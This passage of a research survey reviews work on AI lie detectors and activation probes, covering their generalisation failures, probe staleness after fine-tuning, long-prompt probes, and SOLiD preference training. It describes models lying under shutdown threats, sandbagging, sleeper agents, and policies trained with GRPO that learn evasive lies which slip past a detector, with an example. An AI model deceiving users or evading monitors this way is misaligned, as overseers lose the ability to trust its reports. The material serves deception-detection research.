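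### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

If off-policy text were the main problem, detectors trained on a model's own lies should also recognize new kinds of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families to test this. They asked a model a question neutrally to learn what it believed, then asked again under pressure. In one setting, the prompt said a chess-playing model would be shut down if its rating rose above a limit. They counted the second answer as a possible lie if it contradicted the first. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

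Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than training linear probes. They trained on half of the kinds of lies and held out the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training. On the held-out kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap.

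How well the probes transferred depended on surface similarity between the training and test cases. Training on cases where a model denied an ability involving ASCII text helped detect sandbagging at chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, a model may be unable to identify what caused its answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led models to choose it and then justify the choice without mentioning the star. If the model has no access to the star's influence when it writes the justification, training cannot teach it to report that influence. Second, some of the labeled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with the user, rather than attempts to mislead. Third, a model playing a company spokesperson may temporarily hold the beliefs that go with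 the role. In the last two cases, the labels would be wrong, and a detector could fit them only by learning superficial features of each setting.

The first explanation fits another of their findings, that models detected lies better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. If this explanation is right, a linear probe might do better than a fine-tuned model, because the probe could use information in the activations that the model cannot report.

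The experiment shows that a model's own lies are not enough to train a general lie detector. It does not rule out that they work better than off-policy lies, because the main comparison varied the kind of lie and not who wrote it.

### Lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied lies that models tell because of fine-tuning rather than a prompt. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have various hidden behaviors, producing 13 models. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers used only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

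They tested an Apollo-style probe and two detectors that rely on questions put to the model after its answer. For the Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had lied and used its activations at the "yes" or "no." For the other detector, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and used the probabilities of the model's replies. The table shows median balanced accuracy, then AUROC. Chance is 0.5 for both.

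| Detector | Source of training answers | Prompted lies | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | Existing dataset | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Monitored model | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Monitored model | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse, even the two trained on the monitored model's own answers. The lies in those answers were still off-policy in the strict sense, because the model told them under instructions to lie. Cooney and colleagues fitted new detectors for each of the 13 models, so the drop did not come from using outdated ones. The two probes had the same median AUROC on the learned lies, so much of the difference in their balanced accuracy probably comes from their thresholds, which the researchers set using ordinary chat requests.

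To separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues also put the instructions about gender in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt. The Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 on these prompted lies, so it failed on the new kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the model fine-tuned to behave the same way.

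A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the learned lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this comparison favored it, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Anthropic's probes worked on sleeper agents, which had also learned their behavior in training. A trigger that switches a model from normal to dangerous behavior may change its activations more than a lie about a single fact does, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

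### Covering the kinds of conversation

Another forum experiment kept the author of the text constant and changed the topic. The experimenter ran five smaller models on Apollo's three sets of test answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B, and trained probes on the models' activations. On held-out answers from the same set, the models' average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. When the experimenter tested probes on a different set from the one used to train them, the average AUROC fell to 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

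Probes trained on roleplay did especially badly on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27. They consistently gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The roleplay set contains free conversation and the sandbagging set contains multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format. The result does not contradict Apollo's, because the models tested were much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B and the probes were not trained on the simple statements that Apollo used.

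*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studies how the range of conversations affects how much training data a probe needs. Each probe monitored Gemma-3-27B-IT for one of three things: a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, or a reply that followed the user's instruction. Four other models wrote the training conversations, and existing datasets supplied 14 kinds of test conversation. Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement.

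| What the probe detects | Examples needed, all of the tested kind | Examples needed from a mixed set | Improvement without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | About the same | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | About 2 times as many | 90% |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 11 | About 5 times as many | About two-thirds |

The last column compares the improvement from a mixed set that omits the tested kind of conversation with the improvement from the full mixed set. Instruction probes needed more data because training on one kind of failure did little to help them detect another. For example, a probe trained to detect unjustified refusals may miss a reply that ignores a newly supplied document. No single kind of conversation was especially hard to learn.

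Before they have any real conversations, developers can estimate how many more examples a mixed set will need. They train a probe on one kind of generated conversation and test it on the others. If there are K kinds and the typical AUROC on the others is T, a mixed set should need about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a set of the right kind. The factor is 1 if transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K if transfer is at chance (T = 0.5). For instruction probes, K was 6 and T was 0.80, so the formula gives 3, but the measured factor was about 5.

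Probes trained on real examples of the right kind, taken from the same datasets as the tests, reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples of the same kind leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Coverage thus determined how many examples a probe needed, and the realism of the text limited how well it could perform. The real examples were not Gemma's own output, so their advantage came from matching the test conversations, not from being on-policy.

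Whether the monitored model wrote the training text may matter more when a probe has to detect intentions. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues (2026), who found that the method of generating training data matters most for behaviors defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a lie detector raised many more false alarms when its training data did not cover the conversations it had to judge.

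### Probes that go stale

A probe can also stop working because the monitored model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, modified the models, and retested the same probes on the same prompts, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in the activations. The modifications were quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and fine-tuning with LoRA. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe is unusable if its AUROC fell below 0.70.

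| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Large drops (%) | Unusable probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3 | 0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the changes, probes for personal information showed large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous. AUROC can fall only slightly even when a probe performs much worse at a strict threshold. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

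Fitting new probes to the modified models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes used the wrong direction to detect it. Duan therefore tried to repair the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the original and modified models, learning a map from the modified model's activations to the original's, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations.

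This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Many recovered much more, including the probes for personal information, which returned to about 0.86, almost exactly their original AUROC.

A probe trained on one version of a model can still work on other versions after fine-tuning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behavior, trained on one fine-tuned model, worked well on other fine-tuned models. Those models may have changed in similar ways, whereas Duan compared fine-tuned models with the originals. A developer still has to test the probe after each round of fine-tuning, because the old results no longer apply.

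### Long inputs

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) shows that a probe can fail even when authorship plays no role. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read prompts, which the monitored model does not write in normal use, so training on the model's own answers would not have made the training data more realistic. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

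A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Averaging dilutes the signal when most tokens are not part of the attack. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score +4 before the final sigmoid, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is +1.5, but with 900,000 it is almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is much more likely to contain a high-scoring token. Two probes that used this rule flagged 8% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short conversations.

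Adding long prompts to the training data also worked. A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3% when the training data included long ones. Including long prompts made training cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit in the processors' memory.

The selected probe still performed poorly on other unfamiliar inputs. It missed 9% of ordinary short attacks, but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

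## A lie detector inside preference training

People who compare two answers may prefer a plausible lie to an honest answer, and preference training then rewards the lie. A lie detector could alert them, but the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. The research organization FAR.AI examined this risk in two papers. Its method involves choosing text at three stages: training the detector, collecting pairs of answers, and training the policy.

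### The SOLiD procedure

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call the method SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It assumes that cheap labelers prefer lies they don't recognize, while careful labelers prefer the truth but cost too much to use on everything. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) estimates that checking one coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. The procedure has five steps:

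1. Careful labelers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on the model's activations for those answers.
2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger set of pairs.
3. Answers that score above a threshold go to a careful labeler, and the rest go to a cheap one.
4. The labelers' judgments determine which answer in each pair is preferred.
5. The developer trains the policy on these preferences, either directly with DPO or with a reward model and RL.

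The detector affects the policy only through the labels, which is less direct than adding the detector's score to the reward. The incentive to lie still remains, because the cheap labelers favor any lie the detector misses.

To test the method, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each conversation has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

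The researchers simulated the labelers with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a lie it flagged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these labelers prefer a missed lie to a truthful answer with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 73%, and a flagged lie to a truthful answer with probability σ(−1 − 1) ≈ 12%.

### How exploration can teach a policy to lie

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the DolusChat questions before training. With GRPO, deception depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. The trained policy lied in 8% of its answers when that rate was 95%, and in 93% when it was 57%. Deception exceeded 85% once the rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO on the fixed pairs, deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25% at true positive rates the researchers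 consider realistic.

Under these labels, lying scores higher on average than telling the truth only if the policy can produce the kinds of lies that the detector misses. If the detector flags 70% of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector scores an average of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The truthful answer also ranks higher in about 70% of the pairs.

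GRPO lets the policy find lies that the detector misses by trial and error. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt. Suppose six are truthful, one is a lie of a kind the detector flags, and one is a lie of a kind it misses. If the reward model has learned the labelers' rewards exactly, each truthful answer gets 1, the missed lie gets 2, and the flagged lie gets −1, so the average is 0.875. The missed lie is 1.125 above the average, the truthful answers are 0.125 above it, and the flagged lie is 1.875 below it. The update therefore favors the missed lie most, and the policy samples more answers like it. Under DPO, the policy never tries new lies during training, because the data contains just one lie per prompt, written by another model.

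The lies that got past the detector were often evasive. In one conversation, a virtual museum has a fabricated exhibit about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the record. A plain "yes" received a lie score of over 0.9999. A GRPO-trained policy answered that the company's goals were part of its "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, and this answer scored 0.0006. The detector still gave scores above 0.999 when the researchers translated the lie into Russian or put it into verse.

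These results fit the earlier finding that online training usually satisfies a judge better than offline training does. When lies can fool the judge, this advantage is a risk because the policy may learn to lie. DPO's policy may be honest partly because it learned less about which lies succeed, in which case it may also have learned less about which honest answers are most helpful. DolusChat has no measure of helpfulness, so the experiment cannot show whether DPO's policy was less helpful.

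GRPO also differs from DPO in using a separate reward model, so the source of the text is not the only difference between them. Running DPO on fresh samples from the policy would have isolated the effect of exploration better, but the researchers did not try it.

### When GRPO learned honesty

GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught enough lies or when the KL penalty was strong enough. The penalty's reference model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferred answers, rarely lied.

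When the lie detector's true positive rate was about 68%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Strengthening the penalty brought deception down toward zero. At the weakest penalty settings, the answers also became formulaic, with nearly all of them opening with a phrase like "Initial reports suggest" followed by a vague reference to the facts.

With a true positive rate of about 91%, the penalty mattered much less. One likely reason is that the reward model had fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the preference data, the detector would miss about 18,700 at a true positive rate of 68% but only about 5,300 at 91%. A stronger reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of on preferences, made policies more deceptive at the same true positive rate, which supports this explanation.

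But the number of examples may not explain everything. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this stronger reward model identified rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%.

For DPO, the strength of the penalty made no clear difference, and deception stayed below 10%. Cundy and Gleave present this as a contrast with GRPO, but they tested DPO only at a true positive rate of about 90%, where the penalty also had little effect on GRPO.

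They recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, strong regularization toward an honest model, and off-policy algorithms. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of labeling and using it to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep every policy about 0.15 nats from its reference model. Larger models could have made the problem worse, since a better reward model can learn more precisely which lies succeed.

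Undetected deception fell as model size increased. At a detector true positive rate of 99%, it dropped from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. The 405B result comes from a single run, but the downward trend held without it at true positive rates of 80% and above. At lower rates, the evidence for a trend was weak.

Much of the improvement may come from the models' honesty before training. The smallest original models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they invented facts, and the largest less than 20%. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deceptiveness predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

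The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers measured deception. They had GPT-4o judge whether an answer was deceptive, and counted a lie as undetected if its detector score was below 0.999. At a true positive rate of 99%, the labeling threshold was probably lower than that, so the detector would have caught some of the lies counted as undetected. The judge's instructions also affected the results. On the same answers from an 8B policy, the judge classified 57.5% as deceptive with one version of the instructions and 74% with another. The rates in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

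### Matching the detector to the answers

The original DolusChat answers are off-model for the Llama policies. To make a version in each model's own words, Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled truthful and deceptive answers from the model being trained, often adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." GPT-4o mini checked the answers, and about 90% of the prompts produced a usable pair. The researchers call this data on-policy, although deceptive answers sampled with an added instruction are strictly off-policy.

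They then tested all four combinations of data for the detector and for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included the pairs used for SFT and for the reward model. In the RL stage, the policy always generated its own answers.

| Detector data | Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers flagged | Deception, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' | Other models' | Fewest at both 8B and 70B | Lower |
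| Own | Other models' | More, especially at 70B | Lower |
| Other models' | Own | Most at both sizes | Higher |
| Own | Own | Few at 70B, up to a true positive rate of 90% | Higher |

The worst mismatch came from training the detector on other models' answers and applying it to the policy's own. At high true positive rates, this detector flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful answers. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own text should therefore train the detector on that model's text too.

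However, on-policy data was not better in itself. The detector worked best when other models had written both sets of answers, perhaps because those answers were shorter and contained fewer distracting mistakes. The 8B policies were also more deceptive when fine-tuned on their own answers, even with a matching detector. For the 70B model, the differences in deception between the four combinations were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

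The policy changes during RL, so the detector could also have become outdated. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked this by training new probes on the finished policies' activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception were about the same. The policies had stayed close to their reference models, though, so the detector could still become outdated in longer training.

### Detectors from another dataset

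A developer may have no labeled lies for the task at hand and so have to train the detector on a different dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two such datasets: MASK, which contains about 1,000 examples in which a prompt pressures a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, which contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. With either one, undetected deception was close to the level with a detector trained on DolusChat, but false positives rose. The table shows the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report at a true positive rate of 90%, and the number of careful reviews these would require for every 10,000 truthful answers.

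| Model | Detector data | False positive rate (%) | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3 | 30 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7 | 370 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14 | 1,400 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9 | 190 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67 | 4,300–6,700 |

Similarly, a false positive rate of 50%, as with the mismatched 8B detector, would send 5,000 of every 10,000 truthful answers to careful review.

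The comparison holds the true positive rate constant, so a worse detector raises more false alarms rather than missing more lies. In practice, a developer without labeled lies from the new task could not measure the true positive rate there, so the detector might miss many lies without anyone noticing. Cundy and Gleave's results show that GRPO can turn out badly in that case.

The researchers improved the transferred detectors for Llama by adding a follow-up question like the one in the Did-You-Lie probe, with "Yes" prefilled as the answer. This helped a lot on TrueFalseFacts and a little on MASK, but it made the Qwen detectors worse.

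### What the reviews cost

SOLiD is worthwhile only if it needs fewer careful labels than checking answers at random. Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the number of careful labels:

n/f + N × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

Here n is the number of lies needed to train the detector, f is the share of answers that are lies, N is the number of answers in the preference data, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The first term accounts for finding enough lies to train the detector, and the second accounts for reviewing the answers it flags.

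Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful answers. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 careful labels. The detector then flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful answers, and checking these brings the total to 18,000 labels. If the same 18,000 labels were spent on random checks, they would cover 15% of the data. With a reward of −1 for a caught lie, 2 for a missed lie and 1 for the truth, the average reward for a lie would be 0.15 × (−1) + 0.85 × 2 = 1.55, so lying would be rewarded more than telling the truth. With SOLiD, the average would be 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, as long as the policy did not learn to evade the detector.

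If the false positive rate were 50%, the total would rise to 66,600 answers. Checking that many answers at random would reduce the average reward for a lie to about 0.3, which would also make honesty the better strategy. Random checks would then be the safer choice, because a policy cannot learn to evade them.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips review and automatically rejects every flagged answer. Cundy and Gleave found that it worked about as well as SOLiD at moderate true positive rates, but one policy became much more deceptive when the rate was 95%. They suspected that the rejected truthful answers had revealed more about how the detector works. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase in deception, even with a false positive rate of about 50%. They did not measure whether rejecting so many truthful answers made the policies less capable in other ways.

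### Spontaneous lies and other limits

Most of the lies in the models' own data came from instructions to deceive, but some came from ordinary prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the detectors separately on these spontaneous lies by measuring how often a lie scored higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt (chance is 0.5).

| Model | Detector data | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
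| Llama 8B | Other models' | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | Own | 0.61 |
| Llama 70B | Other models' | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | Own | 0.72 |

The same measure was between 0.90 and 1.00 for lies told under instruction. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. Training on the model's own answers helped somewhat, but most of the lies in that training data were also told under instruction.

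These failures are hard to interpret because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some may not have been lies. In one case, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donation shipments. The answer labeled deceptive discloses, in almost the same words as the truthful answer, that explosives had passed through undetected. The samples were also small, with 271 spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 122 from the 70B model.

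Both papers trained policies only on DolusChat, where every pair contains one truthful and one deceptive answer. Real preference data would often pair two honest answers of different quality. The prompt also contains the facts that expose each lie, so a language model reading the conversation could catch many of these lies without a probe. Probes would be more valuable for lies that the text does not reveal, but neither paper tested such lies. They also did not test reasoning models, whose written reasoning gives developers something else to monitor but may make deception harder for a probe to detect.
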